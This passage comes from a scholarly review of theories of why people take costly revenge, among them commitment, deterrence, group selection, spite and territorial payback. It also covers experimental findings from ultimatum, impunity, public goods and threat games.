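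They consider a limiting case in which a highly valued partner commits an offence that nobody else can learn of, then shows convincingly that she will never do it again. Revenge would then deter nothing, so the estimate of future risk should hold it back. Under the commitment theory, the disposition to punish should persist even in this case. If an apology, however sincere, reliably prevented punishment, a first mover could grab $17 and apologise afterwards, and the disposition would not protect its owner from the first grab.

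The psychologists Mark McCoy and Todd Shackelford doubt that genuine forgiveness could evolve. They argue that the harm is certain while the benefits of forgiving are only probable, so selection should favour people who pretend to forgive and retaliate when it suits them. But the victim has already suffered the harm whether or not he forgives, so it can't count as a cost of forgiving. Their argument still applies to the risk that the offender will do it again, which McCullough and colleagues already include among their estimates.

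### Were there ever encounters without consequences?

The economist Herbert Gintis disputes the claim that one-shot revenge is a misfire, and he treats Frank's theory as another version of the same reputation argument. He points out that people today cooperate more when their reputation is at stake, and that they could have evolved to notice the difference only if encounters without reputational stakes had been common and had mattered. Hunter-gatherers sometimes act anonymously, for example by hiding a kill. Our ancestors also traded, married and fought across wide networks rather than spending their lives among the same few people.

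The hidden kill is a weak example. It shows that people could do wrong in secret, but nobody can take revenge for an offence he doesn't know about. Gintis needs an example of a victim who knew who had wronged him, could retaliate, and had nothing to gain by it later. His point about wide networks is better, because a trader from a distant band might well have cheated someone and never come back.

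In their reply, *Putting revenge and forgiveness in an evolutionary context*, McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2012) discuss eight issues, including what present-day behaviour can and cannot show about an adaptation. They also warn against confusing immediate causes with evolutionary ones. Kieran O'Connor and Gabrielle Adams had objected that avengers act on emotion and are insensitive to deterrence. The distinction deals with this objection because anger could be how a deterrence system works.

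The reply cites a 2011 model by Delton and colleagues, in which people evolve to be generous in one-shot encounters because they can't be sure that an encounter is one-shot. The same reasoning applies to revenge. Punishing a grab costs the second mover $3. If he meets the first mover again and she has learned not to grab, he gets $13 instead of $3, so punishing is worthwhile when the chance of another meeting is above 30%. If another meeting would lead to five more games, a chance above 6% is enough. Selection could therefore favour revenge on people the avenger will probably never see again.

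So even if Gintis is right that such encounters were common, that would not refute the deterrence theory. The disagreement depends on how reliably people could recognise these encounters at the time, which nobody can now measure.

### Punishing for the group

Gintis himself thinks people take revenge when someone has wronged them morally or broken a norm of the community, because they have made its norms their own. He has to explain how a moral motive could spread when acting on it leaves people worse off, and one possible explanation is selection between groups. In a 2003 model by the anthropologist Robert Boyd with Gintis and others, people copy their more successful neighbours, and groups with more cooperation tend to defeat and replace groups with less.

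In a group where nobody punishes, someone who contributes to the common good does worse than a free-rider by whatever he gives up to contribute, however few free-riders there are. Someone who contributes and also punishes does worse than someone who only contributes, but only while there are free-riders to punish. If punishing a free-rider costs $1, a punisher pays $10 in a group with ten free-riders, $1 in a group with one, and nothing in a group with none. Selection against punishers is therefore weak where they have already driven out free-riding, and a modest advantage of their group over other groups can outweigh it. Like the vengeful in Friedman and Singh's models, punishers do badly while they are rare, so the argument better explains how they persist than how they get started.

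If punishment evolved through selection between groups, punishers should care about wrongs done to others. McCullough and colleagues cite a public goods experiment by Carpenter and Matthews in which people could also punish members of another group. About 90% never did, and the average spent on punishing outsiders was about ten cents, roughly a seventh of what the same people spent on low contributors in their own group. They see this as support for the revenge account. But selection between groups favours disciplining one's own group and does not favour improving a rival one, so the result fits both accounts.

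### Doing better than the neighbours

Natural selection depends on relative success, and a person can get ahead of his competitors by making them worse off. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1970 that selection can favour spite for this reason. Suppose N people compete, and one of them pays c to inflict a loss of h on another. He is c worse off, while the average loss among the other N − 1 is h/(N − 1). He gains on them if

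h/(N − 1) > c.

Punishing a grab costs $3 and destroys $17, so the condition holds if N is 6 or less. In a larger population, too much of the benefit goes to bystanders, who gain relative to the first mover without paying anything.

Spite can still spread in larger populations if the harm falls mainly on people of a different type. The philosophers Patrick Forber and Rory Smead showed this in 2014 with a model of the ultimatum game. When players meet people unlike themselves more often than they would by chance, those who reject low offers out of spite can spread, and their willingness to harm others helps fair offers spread too.

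Hetzer and Sornette (2009), in *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment*, simulated a related motive. In their model, people play a public goods game in groups of four, at first contributing nothing and punishing no one. Each can spend money to punish anyone who contributed less than they did, and the punished person loses three times the amount spent. The punisher spends k times the difference between their contributions. In laboratory experiments k is about 0.2, so someone who contributed 10 units more than another person spends 2 to make that person lose 6.

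In one version of the simulation, a person changes her k slightly, up or down at random, whenever she has contributed at least as much as the others on average and earned no more than they did. People who run out of money die, and slightly mutated copies of the survivors replace them. Punishment evolved to about the level that experimenters observe. But Hetzer and Sornette gave everyone in this version the same dislike of unfair disadvantage from the start, so it doesn't show how that dislike could evolve. Someone with that dislike also has a grievance, which a spiteful person doesn't need. Their rule also leaves out antisocial punishment, which occurs in the experiments.

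### An older and simpler motive

Several commentators think that McCullough and colleagues proposed more psychological mechanisms than the evidence requires. Holbrook, Fessler and Gervais argue that anger, combined with general abilities such as forecasting and managing one's reputation, would produce the same behaviour without a separate system for revenge. They regard this as a dispute about theory that more data will not settle. Dellis and Spurrett suggest that a single system could return both favours and injuries. They say they would change their minds if researchers found people, perhaps with brain damage, who could still repay kindness but not harm.

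In *Payback without Bookkeeping*, Wiegman argues that to track how much others value him, an avenger must tell deliberate harm from accidents, an ability researchers have found in only a handful of species besides humans. Yet a male rat attacks a stranger in its territory even if it has never fought before. If the intruder can't escape, the attacks can go on for almost an hour, long after the intruder has switched to defending itself. Rats that lose a fight tend to give way in the next one, so Wiegman thinks the resident has already achieved all the deterrence it needs by then.

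He explains such attacks with the "war of attrition", a model in which two animals compete for something and the one that holds out longer gets it. Suppose the prize is worth $10 and waiting is costly. At the stable outcome, each animal chooses its waiting time at random and is prepared to lose $10 on average. Each wins half the time, which is worth $5, but spends an average of $5 before one gives up, so on average neither gains anything. If they tossed a coin instead, each would gain $5 on average.

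Ownership can settle a contest as a coin toss would, if the animal that arrived first keeps the prize and the other leaves. But if owners never fought back, an intruder that ignored this rule would win every time. The rule therefore lasts only if owners are ready to fight for as long as they would have without it. A rule-breaker then gets $10 when it is the owner and nothing on average when it intrudes. Its overall average is $5, no better than that of animals that obey the rule. Wiegman proposes that payback began as this readiness to fight. It needs no record of past wrongs, only a trigger such as an unfamiliar smell or the loss of an expected reward, and he thinks humans later attached more complicated expectations to it.

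Wiegman's proposal explains why people can be furious with a vending machine. His evidence against deterrence is less persuasive, because a caged intruder cannot leave, which is what the resident wants it to do. Wiegman also holds that the motive benefits the population by keeping rule-breakers out. The model doesn't require a benefit to the population, because a strategy is stable in it when no individual would do better by switching to another.

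### What the theories predict

Suppose someone grabs, and her victim can pay to make her lose money. The punishment is "secret" if she never learns that anyone punished her. Few of the theorists discuss all five circumstances, so many of these predictions are inferences from the mechanism.

| Account | Secret | Never repeated | Cost rises | Audience | Valued partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
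| Commitment | Still punishes | Still punishes | Punishes less, but beyond any later gain | Little change once angry | Still punishes |
| Revenge and forgiveness systems | Punishes less, unless the system misfires | Often punishes, as a misfire | Punishes less | Punishes more | Forgives if the risk of repetition is low |
| Anger as bargaining | Prefers to confront her | Often punishes, as a misfire | Punishes less | More, if onlookers' regard is at stake | Angrier, but content with better treatment |
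| Group selection | Still punishes, from principle | Still punishes | Punishes less | No change in the basic model | Still punishes |
| Relative-payoff spite | Still punishes | Still punishes a competitor | Stops once cost exceeds h/(N − 1) | No change | Spares relatives, not rivals |
| Ancient payback | Still punishes | Still punishes | Persists up to the value at stake | No change | Still punishes, unless affection intervenes |

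Every account allows for people punishing someone they will never meet again, so observing such punishment does not favour any of them. All of them also predict less punishment the more the punisher must sacrifice. The level of sacrifice at which people stop punishing might distinguish the accounts, but only if experimenters knew how many rivals or future meetings the avenger's mind was allowing for.

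Testing whether people punish in secret is more useful. If they punish just as readily when the wrongdoer will never know, deterrence and bargaining look less likely, although supporters of those accounts can again reply that the system is misfiring. The other four accounts would all remain possible.

An audience should affect revenge most if revenge evolved to deter onlookers. One study found that the presence of a third person doubled the likelihood that a street argument between two men would turn violent, though Bolton and Zwick found no such effect of observers on punishment in the laboratory. Even a reliable effect would not be clear evidence of deterrence, because people may punish in public to look trustworthy. Leniency towards a valued partner is also unclear evidence for a separate forgiveness system, because the avenger loses more by harming such a partner, and under every account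 people punish less when they would lose more by it. A test for a forgiveness system would have to keep that loss fixed and vary only the risk that the partner will offend again.

None of the five circumstances separates spite from the other explanations. A better test would be to let the first mover receive her $17 by luck instead of by grabbing it. A spiteful man would pay the same $3 to destroy it, but on most of the other accounts the man would have nothing to punish. On Wiegman's account, the man might still attack if he had been counting on the money.

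## Experiments on punishing when it brings no gain

A responder in an ultimatum game who rejects a stranger's offer gives up money and, if the two never meet again, gains nothing from it. If anger makes people carry out threats at their own expense, some responders should reject offers anyway. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, summarize decades of experiments in which responders rejected offers of about 20% of the money about half the time, and smaller offers more often.

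Every theory of revenge allows for this, so the more useful experiments change what a rejection costs or achieves and test whether people keep rejecting.

### Larger sums

A responder who rejects an offer of one fifth gives up $2 when the sum being split is $10 and $2,000 when it is $10,000. In both cases, the proposer loses $4 for each dollar the responder gives up. A responder who cares only about that ratio will make the same choice in both cases.

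Dufwenberg and colleagues' formula for anger implies that people should punish more as stakes rise, because larger stakes increase both their frustration and the harm they can do. In the deterrence game, a man who expected the first mover to share punishes a grab if θ is above 3/170. If all the payoffs are a hundred times larger, the threshold falls to 3/17,000.

People reject low offers in ultimatum games less often when the sums are large enough. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) cite several earlier experiments in which responders hardly changed their behaviour as the stakes rose. Their own experiment, in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, used much larger sums and a design that produced many low offers, so that they could observe the responses. Responders were less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage when the total was larger, and rejection rates approached zero as the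 stakes rose.

People seem to have a limit on how much they will pay to punish an insult. Someone whose limit is $50 would refuse an offer of $2 out of $10 but accept $2,000 out of $10,000. Pinker's doomsday machine has no such limit. Friedman and Singh's avenger is closer to this pattern, since he spends a fixed amount on revenge regardless of how much harm it does.

How much people punish also depends on the price. Drouvelis, Hanaki and Shimodaira (2024), in *Deterring Exploitation*, studied a game in which one player can take another's money and the victim can retaliate. Victims punished substantially more when retaliating was free. Similarly, second movers in Dufwenberg and colleagues' threat experiment punished less when the price went up.

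### Time to cool down

Anger can commit a person to punishing only if it lasts until he has punished. In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) tested how long it lasts by making responders wait. They paired 168 students in Maastricht to divide €10. Some responders answered as soon as they saw the offer and then filled in a questionnaire. Others saw the offer and spent about ten minutes on the questionnaire before answering. Those who answered immediately accepted none of the €1 offers and 16% of the €2 offers, while those who waited accepted 66% and 75%.

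These percentages come from few people, because each treatment had only 42 responders and only some received low offers. Responders answered questions during the wait, so their anger may have faded because time passed or because they were distracted. It made no detectable difference whether the questions concerned favourite colours, intelligence-test puzzles or social justice.

Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, found much less cooling in an internet experiment with 1,250 participants. Proposers could offer an even split of €10 or keep €8 for themselves. Responders answered, then learned that they could change their answer 24 hours later. Of the responders offered €2 in cash, 42.6% rejected it at first and 39.4% still rejected it the next day. Other pairs played for lottery tickets with €500 prizes, each ticket worth €1 on average. Of the responders offered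 two tickets, 27.7% refused at first and 20.5% a day later.

Oechssler and colleagues use the lottery to imitate high stakes. But two tickets gave a responder only about one chance in 250 of winning, so the result may reflect how people value small chances more than how they behave when a lot of money is at risk.

Oddly, a ten-minute wait did more than a wait of a whole day. This may be because responders in Maastricht had not yet answered when their wait began, while those in the internet experiment had. Some of the latter may have stuck to a refusal to avoid admitting that they had been hasty. If so, having said no binds people more firmly than being angry does, which is closer to Schelling's idea of staking one's reputation than to Frank's theory. Oechssler and colleagues also counted the 7% or so who never came back as having kept their first answer.

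Shorter delays have less consistent effects. Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) cite an experiment in which responders who had to answer quickly rejected more unfair offers. Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014), in *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, made people wait between one and fifteen seconds and found that the effect depended on the offer. People rejected 90:10 splits quickly. They accepted 60:40 splits when they answered fast, but rejected them more often after a longer delay. People may need a few seconds to notice that a mildly unfair offer is something to be angry about.

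### Rejecting when the proposer keeps her money

In an impunity game, unlike in all these games, the proposer loses nothing when the responder refuses. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), by the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, compares the ultimatum game with the impunity game and the private impunity game. In one of the paper's three studies, responders decided in advance how to answer each possible offer. In another they answered a single offer, and in the third they answered a series of offers. An unfair offer gave the responder ¥200, about $2, out of ¥1,000.

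In the ultimatum game, 60–70% of responders rejected unfair offers. In the impunity game, 30–40% rejected them, even though the proposer kept ¥800 either way. About the same share rejected them in a private version of the impunity game, where the proposer would never learn of the rejection.

Neither a dislike of inequality nor a wish to return harm for harm can explain these rejections, because they make the outcome less equal and do nothing to the proposer. Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that anger or moral disgust leads people to disregard the immediate consequences of their actions. In their view, such emotions commit people to behaving consistently, which preserves their integrity and, over time, earns them a reputation for reliability. On this account, a person should refuse an insulting offer even when nobody can tell, because someone who first checks whether anyone is watching isn't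 committed to refusing.

These rejections fit poorly with a theory of deterrence, however. Suppose the second mover in the deterrence game could throw away his own $3 but could not reduce the first mover's $17. Even if she were certain he would do it, she would have no reason to share. Selection for deterrence should therefore produce people who want the first mover to lose money, and such people gain nothing from a rejection that doesn't reduce her payoff. Both Dufwenberg and colleagues' formula and Friedman and Singh's model imply that an angry man in this position would keep the $3.

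Anger may work more crudely than the models suppose. Outside the laboratory, refusing a bad deal usually deprives the other side of something, so evolution could have produced an urge to refuse insulting deals regardless of who loses. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because it could then explain rejection whether or not the proposer suffers. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) suggests a simpler motive that doesn't involve punishment, which is that people don't want to be part of an unfair interaction.

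The responders may also have worried about what the experimenter would think of them. In two of the three studies, they sealed their answer in an envelope and gave it to an experimenter, who later handed it back, possibly with money inside. In *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) removed this possible worry for some of the 427 students they tested in Hefei, China. Each student played one version of the impunity game, either alone in a cubicle or with an experimenter watching, and then dropped a sealed envelope into a ballot box. The experimenters had made up the offers, but the students believed they came from earlier participants. The table gives the percentage who refused 2 yuan out of 10.

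| | Proposer would learn of a rejection | Proposer would not learn of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimenter watching | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Alone | 52.6% | 31.3% |

When the proposer would not find out, students who were alone rejected offers only a little over half as often as students with an experimenter watching. Much of the apparent disregard for consequences seems to have been concern about an onlooker's opinion. The 31% who still rejected offers when alone (26 of 83 students) are the best evidence that some people will give up money when nobody else is affected and nobody will know.

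Two details make that figure less impressive. Two yuan was worth only about 30 US cents. The students also marked on a sheet, for no pay, how they would answer other offers. Among those who were alone and whose proposer would not find out, 36% said they would reject 2 yuan out of 10, 24% said they would reject 8 yuan, and 8% said they would reject an even split. An offer of 8 yuan seems unlikely to make anyone angry, so discomfort at taking part in a lopsided split, or careless marking, could also account for many of the refusals of low offers.

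### More anger and fewer rejections

Some other experiments have found hardly any rejections in impunity games. Bolton and Zwick ran one of these, and Yamagishi and colleagues attributed its result to the instructions, which did not describe the responder's choice as accepting or rejecting. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, did describe the choice that way and still found few rejections.

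The two games are hard to compare because proposers who know that a rejection can't hurt them may make more unfair offers, and responders who come to expect unfair offers may mind them less. Buskens and colleagues therefore told only the responders which game they were playing. In each of 48 rounds, a proposer chose between an even split and an 80:20 split, knowing that a rejection was equally likely to take away her share or leave it alone. Proposers saw only their total points at the end, so a responder could not use a rejection to teach proposers to make fairer offers or to build a reputation.

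In a study by Buskens and colleagues, responders rejected 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game. Yet they afterwards reported more anger about unfair offers in the impunity game, though the average there was only 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4. Participants in *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* (2015) also rejected unequal offers less often in the impunity game, even though they rated the offers there as less fair.

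Buskens and colleagues also recorded the brain activity and facial muscles of four responders in each session. Unfair offers made people frown very slightly more, but a frown did not make a rejection more likely. An electrical response over the front of the brain, about 0.3 seconds after the offer appeared, did predict rejection. Researchers associate this response with violated expectations. It predicted rejection mainly among "prosocial" responders, who had given weight to another person's payoff in a separate test. Prosocial responders rejected 46% of unfair ultimatum offers, compared with 27% for individualistic responders. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence*, had found no such difference.

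Buskens and colleagues conclude that people reject offers because of their preferences about who gets what, and that the gap between the two games refutes the emotional commitment account. The gap does count against Yamagishi's version, in which anger makes people ignore consequences. But the models in which a taste for revenge evolves predict the gap, because in them anger is one of a person's preferences. A man who wants the proposer to lose money will reject in the ultimatum game but keep his share in the impunity game, where he may well be angrier because he can't punish her.

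The facial recordings are a more direct challenge. If frowning doesn't predict who will reject an offer, a proposer would learn little by watching for a frown. But the evidence is weak, because each responder saw only about 20 unfair offers, and tiny brow movements in the two seconds after an offer may be a poor measure of anger. Responders with electrodes made only 24 rejections in the impunity game, too few for Buskens and colleagues to analyse.

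Experiments that put people in a bad mood beforehand suggest that emotions affect whether they reject offers. *Negative incidental emotions augment fairness sensitivity* (2016) cites studies in which anger, disgust and sadness each led responders to reject more often. Because sadness doesn't usually make people want to retaliate, these findings aren't evidence that anger has a special role.

### Telling her what he thinks

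In an ordinary ultimatum game, a responder can show the proposer what he thinks of her offer only by rejecting it. Xiao and Houser paired 296 students, had each pair divide $20 once, and gave some responders a card on which they could write to the proposer. She had already made her offer, so nothing the responder wrote could improve it. Among responders offered $4 or less, 12 of the 20 who could not write rejected the offer, compared with 6 of the 19 who could. Most of those 19 wrote something that independent readers classed as negative, including one who wrote "You suck, you are lucky I'm broke!" and accepted the offer.

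The groups are small, and the difference reaches the usual standard of significance only on a one-sided test. But a later study, *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (2023), supports the basic finding and helps to explain it. People playing a prisoner's dilemma punished less if they could tell the other player how they felt, but not if they could only express it in private. Apparently people need the other person to hear how they feel, which would also explain why the students in Hefei who were alone rejected so much more often when the proposer would find out.

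Xiao and Houser suggest several reasons why a note might replace a rejection. The note may itself be a punishment, since insults are unpleasant to read. Or it may let the responder take the money without seeming to accept an inferior position.

Both possibilities weaken the commitment. The buyer in Schelling's essay could get out of his bet only if the third party agreed to cancel it, whereas these responders could get out of their commitment just by writing on a card. A proposer who doesn't mind being insulted can therefore make a low offer more safely. These proposers knew about the cards but did not offer noticeably less, perhaps because they had not experienced how much difference the cards would make.

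### Disliking being behind

A responder may also reject an offer because he dislikes ending up with less than the proposer. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, argue that this dislike drives rejections, and they call it "spite". Their sense of the word is narrower than a willingness to take a loss to make someone worse off whether or not she is ahead.

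The people in their model also have a moral concern, in that they give some weight to how they would fare if everyone behaved as they do. Let α be the strength of a responder's spite and κ, between 0 and 1, the strength of his moral concern. If the proposer offers him x out of $10, accepting leaves him 10 − 2x behind her. In the simplest case, where he values money in proportion to its amount, accepting is worth

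(1 − κ)x − α(10 − 2x)

to him, and rejecting is worth 0. He therefore rejects any offer below 10α/(1 − κ + 2α), as long as he would offer at least that much himself.

A responder without spite (α = 0) never rejects a positive offer, however moral he is. If α is ¼, he rejects anything below $1.67 if he has no moral concern, and anything below $2.50 if κ is ½. Moral concern thus leads him to reject more offers only if he is also spiteful.

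Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe then use data from a 2024 experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger to estimate how strong these motives are in three types of people. They predict that two of the types reject low offers. In a dictator game, where the proposer divides the money and the responder has no say, one of these two types gives nothing and the other gives a substantial share. Both have about the same moral concern. The predicted rejection thresholds are lower than experimenters usually observe.

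Spite is both necessary and sufficient for rejection in this model, largely because the model has no term for anger or for returning harm, so only a dislike of being behind could make rejection attractive. Like other preferences over outcomes, that dislike can't explain why the proposer's alternatives matter, as Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found, or why responders reject offers in an impunity game, where refusing puts them even further behind. The model's prediction about types is more useful. If generous and stingy people both reject low offers, an observer can learn little from a rejection about whether the responder cares about fairness.

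### Punishment that the offender doesn't hear about

Someone who punishes to change an offender's behaviour should see little point in it if the offender won't find out in time. Fudenberg and Pathak (2009), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, tested this with a public goods game played by 132 people from universities around Boston, in groups of four that changed every round. Each person had 20 tokens and received 0.4 tokens for every token that anyone in the group contributed to a shared fund. Contributing a token therefore lost the contributor 0.6 tokens but gained the group as a whole 0.6.

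After seeing what the others had contributed, each member could spend tokens to punish them, and each token spent took three from the target. In the open sessions, people learned after every round how much punishment they had received. In the hidden sessions, they learned only the total, after ten rounds.

Hiding the punishment did not reduce it. The share of people who punished in a given round was about 13 percentage points higher in the hidden sessions, and people spent slightly more on punishment. They also reacted more strongly to free-riding. Someone who contributed ten tokens less than the rest of her group received about 2.2 tokens' worth of punishment in the hidden sessions and about 1 in the open ones. Nearly a third of the participants in the hidden sessions were still punishing in the last round.

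Fudenberg and Pathak think people enjoy punishing, in a sense that includes anger and a desire for retribution. People punished about as much in the second ten rounds, when there was no later behaviour to improve, as in the first ten. So the hope of improving behaviour in the second ten can't have mattered much to those who punished in the first.

The hidden and open groups may have differed from the start, so the results don't show that secrecy makes people more punitive. Only two of the six sessions were open, and people in the hidden sessions contributed more from the first round, before anyone had punished. Offenders also learned of their punishment in the end, which punishers could look forward to.

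Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, ruled out deterrence as the only motive by letting people punish someone who would never know they had been punished. Victims often paid to do this, as did observers who had not been harmed. People who said they wanted to deter tended to punish in ways that could deter, but those who said they wanted retribution were no more likely than others to punish in secret. This is another reason not to rely on people's own accounts of why they take revenge.

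Secret punishment is better evidence for the commitment theory than a rejection in an impunity game, because the offender actually loses money. Supporters of the deterrence and bargaining accounts can still argue that secret punishment is a normally useful response triggered in a situation where it brings no gain.

### Brain scans

Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of responders in an ultimatum game to look for the motive behind rejections. They found that rejections coincided with more activity in the anterior insula, a region that researchers often associate with disgust and anger. Unfair offers also activated part of the prefrontal cortex that helps people control their impulses.

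Neuroscientists have disagreed about whether that part of the cortex restrains an urge to reject the offer or an urge to take the money. Grimm and Mengel think their experiment supports the first view, because responders who had to wait rejected much less often. But if the urge to reject fades by itself, waiting would have the same effect without any restraint.

De Quervain and colleagues (2004) scanned people who were deciding how to punish a partner for abusing their trust. The punishment either took money from the partner or was only symbolic. The dorsal striatum, which is involved in processing rewards, was more active when the partner would lose money. People with more activity there were willing to pay more to punish.

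This second result fits the commitment models well, since it suggests that people look forward to the other person's loss and not just to making a gesture. But it doesn't identify their motive. The striatum responds to many kinds of reward, and someone might also find it rewarding to uphold a norm or get ahead of a rival. The insula isn't specific either, because it responds to pain and many other things.

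People also reject fewer offers when they believe that a computer made them, as *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* (2024) points out. Anger could explain this if it needs someone to blame, but so could spite, because a spiteful person has little reason to deny money to a computer that has no use for it.

### Whether people punish enough to deter

Anger can make people accept a small loss to punish a wrongdoer, but they still respond to the size of that loss and to whether the wrongdoer suffers. How much this limits the commitment theory depends on how often responders would reject a proposer's offer.

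Suppose a proposer has $10 and can offer either $5, which responders almost always accept, or $2. If a fraction p of responders reject the $2, offering it earns her an average of $8(1 − p). That is less than the $5 she would keep from an even split only if p is above 37.5%. The table shows this calculation for the experiments in which responders faced an 80:20 split, with every sum rescaled to $10.

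| Experiment | Condition | Responders who reject | Proposer's average from the low offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiao and Houser | No message allowed | 50% | $4.00 |
| | Message allowed | 20% | $6.40 |
| Grimm and Mengel | Immediate answer | 84% | $1.30 |
| | After ten minutes | 25% | $6.00 |
| Oechssler and colleagues | Cash, immediate answer | 42.6% | $4.60 |
| | Cash, next day | 39.4% | $4.90 |
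| | Lottery, immediate answer | 27.7% | $5.80 |
| | Lottery, next day | 20.5% | $6.40 |
| Buskens and colleagues | Ultimatum game | 33.3% | $5.30 |

In three of the four experiments, responders who answer at once, for small amounts of cash and with no other way to complain, reject low offers often enough to make such offers a mistake for a selfish proposer. If responders can write a note or have ten minutes to calm down, she does better by offering $2. A low offer would work even better for her at the stakes Andersen and colleagues used, where hardly anyone rejected.

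These are averages, and people differ a great deal. In Fudenberg and Pathak's experiments, between 15% and 50% of participants never punished anyone, depending on the session, while between 40% and 80% punished in at least two rounds. In the Dutch experiment, all 24 impunity rejections by the people with electrodes came from eight of them. The commitment theory depends on differences like these, but the proposers in these experiments faced anonymous strangers and could not tell which of them would reject.

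## Experiments on whether threats and anger make others yield

A second mover can most easily warn the first mover that he would punish a grab by telling her. Under standard game theory she has no reason to heed the message, but under the frustration model of anger she does, because sending it can change how much he expects to get, and his anger depends on that expectation.

### How a threat can make itself credible

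In that model, a second mover who was sure the first mover would share has a frustration of 10 after a grab, and punishes if θ is above about 0.018. A second mover who was sure of a grab always accepts it.

Most people are less certain than that, and their own plans then affect how angry they get. Suppose he thinks she is as likely to share as to grab. If he plans to accept a grab, he expects $8 on average, so a grab frustrates him by 5, and he will stick to the plan only if θ is below 3/85, about 0.035. If he plans to punish, he expects only $6.50, so a grab frustrates him by 3.5, and he will punish only if θ is above 0.050. If his θ lies between these values, he can't hold to either plan, because planning to accept raises his expectations enough that a grab would make him punish, while planning to punish lowers them enough that he would accept. The best he can do is leave the choice partly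 to chance. Dufwenberg and colleagues allow for this in their experiment by asking people for the percentage chance that they would punish.

Suppose he tells her that he will punish a grab, and she believes him. If he realises that she believes him, he expects her to share. A grab would then frustrate him by 10, and a θ just above 0.018 is enough to make him punish. He would be angry enough to carry out the threat because she had believed it. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that there can be an equilibrium in which he threatens and she shares, but in which she would have grabbed and he would have accepted if he had kept quiet. They assume that he measures his frustration against what he expected after sending the threat, not before.

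By the same reasoning, a threat can have no effect. If first movers ignore threats and second movers know it, sending a threat doesn't raise the second mover's hopes, so a grab doesn't frustrate him and he accepts it. The model therefore shows how threats could work but doesn't predict that they will.

A threat might also enrage the person who receives it. A first mover who had counted on $17, but now believes the second mover would punish a grab, can expect at most $7. If her own θ is above 7/130, about 0.054, she would rather grab and get nothing than let him have $13. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that no equilibrium with definite plans contains such a standoff. A second mover who foresaw her defiance would expect the grab, feel no frustration and accept, but real second movers may not foresee it.

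Battigalli and colleagues prove that in games like this one, a second mover who is prone to anger earns at least as much money as one who never gets angry. But the proof assumes that players predict each other correctly, so they rarely provoke someone who would punish them. In the laboratory, players misjudge each other more often, and about 15% of all the games that Dufwenberg and colleagues ran ended with both players getting nothing.

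### What threats did in the laboratory

That experiment involved 294 people at Virginia Tech. Each played 20 rounds in the same role with changing partners and was paid for one round picked at random. In half of the 16 sessions, the second mover could send the first mover a message of up to 140 characters. Punishing cost the second mover between $1 and $5, and the first mover always gained $10 by grabbing if the second mover didn't punish.

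The table's second column gives the chance of punishment above which a first mover who cares only about money should share. The other columns show what people did.

| Cost of punishing | Chance that should deter | Grabs punished, no messages | Grabs punished, messages | First movers who shared, no messages | First movers who shared, messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 53% | 65% | 50% | 68% | 85% |
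| $2 | 56% | 48% | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| $3 | 59% | 38% | 31% | 35% | 63% |
| $4 | 63% | 23% | 24% | 14% | 35% |
| $5 | 67% | 8% | 20% | 8% | 25% |

Without messages, the punishment rate fell from 65% when punishing cost $1 to 8% when it cost $5. The model predicts a fall, since the θ a man needs to punish is about six times as high at $5 as at $1. Second movers punished often enough to make grabbing a mistake only when punishing cost $1.

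First movers shared more often in every version when second movers could send messages. But the punishment rate over all the games, including a longer version described below, was about 30% both with and without messages. In the message sessions it stayed below the deterring level in every row, so first movers seem to have yielded more often than their own financial interest required.

These rates cover only the grabs that happened, and first movers probably grabbed most often from people whose messages worried them least. Stated expectations avoid this problem because everyone reported them before anyone chose. Without messages, first movers put the chance of punishment at 41% on average, and second movers planned to punish with a probability of 38%. Messages raised the first movers' estimate by 19 percentage points, to 60%, but the second movers' planned probability by only 7, to 45%.

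Just over half of the messages in the deterrence games were threats. First movers shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% of the time after any other message. Second movers punished 43% of grabs that followed a threat and 18% of other grabs.

In the longer version, the first mover had to grab twice before the second mover could respond, and the second mover could write to her only after her first grab. This was a harder test for a threat, since she had already shown that she wanted the money. She backed down 55% of the time if the second mover threatened her and 34% of the time if he wrote something else.

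More than half of the threats that first movers defied were bluffs. Making a threat is free, so a bluffer has the same advantage over a real avenger as the fakers in the evolutionary models. If first movers share with each 66% of the time in the $3 version, the bluffer averages about $9.60 and the avenger about $8.60.

### Whether a threat binds the person who makes it

Because the second movers chose what to write, those who already meant to punish may have been more likely to threaten. They would then follow through more often than others even if writing a threat had no effect on them. A questionnaire after the games gives some evidence for this explanation, since second movers who described themselves as more willing to punish unfair treatment had sent more threats. The overall punishment rate also did not change, which fits the idea that threats only revealed who was going to punish anyway.

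Dufwenberg and colleagues partly deal with this by comparing each person with himself. The odds that a second mover would punish were about 3.4 times as high in games where he had made a threat as in games where he hadn't. This comparison controls for lasting differences between people, but someone could still have threatened only in the games when he felt like punishing.

The rise in planned punishment from 38% to 45% is better evidence, because the experimenters decided which sessions would have messages. It suggests that being able to threaten made people somewhat readier to punish. But this comparison is also flawed, because second movers in the message sessions described themselves as more vengeful at the end. Either the two groups differed from the start or sending threats affected how people saw themselves.

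A better test would have a computer decide at random which second movers send a threat, without the first movers knowing this. If the frustration model is right, a second mover should be as likely to carry out a threat the computer picked as one he wrote himself, provided he thinks the first mover believes it. If people follow through because they take pride in keeping their word, he should be less likely to carry out the computer's threat.

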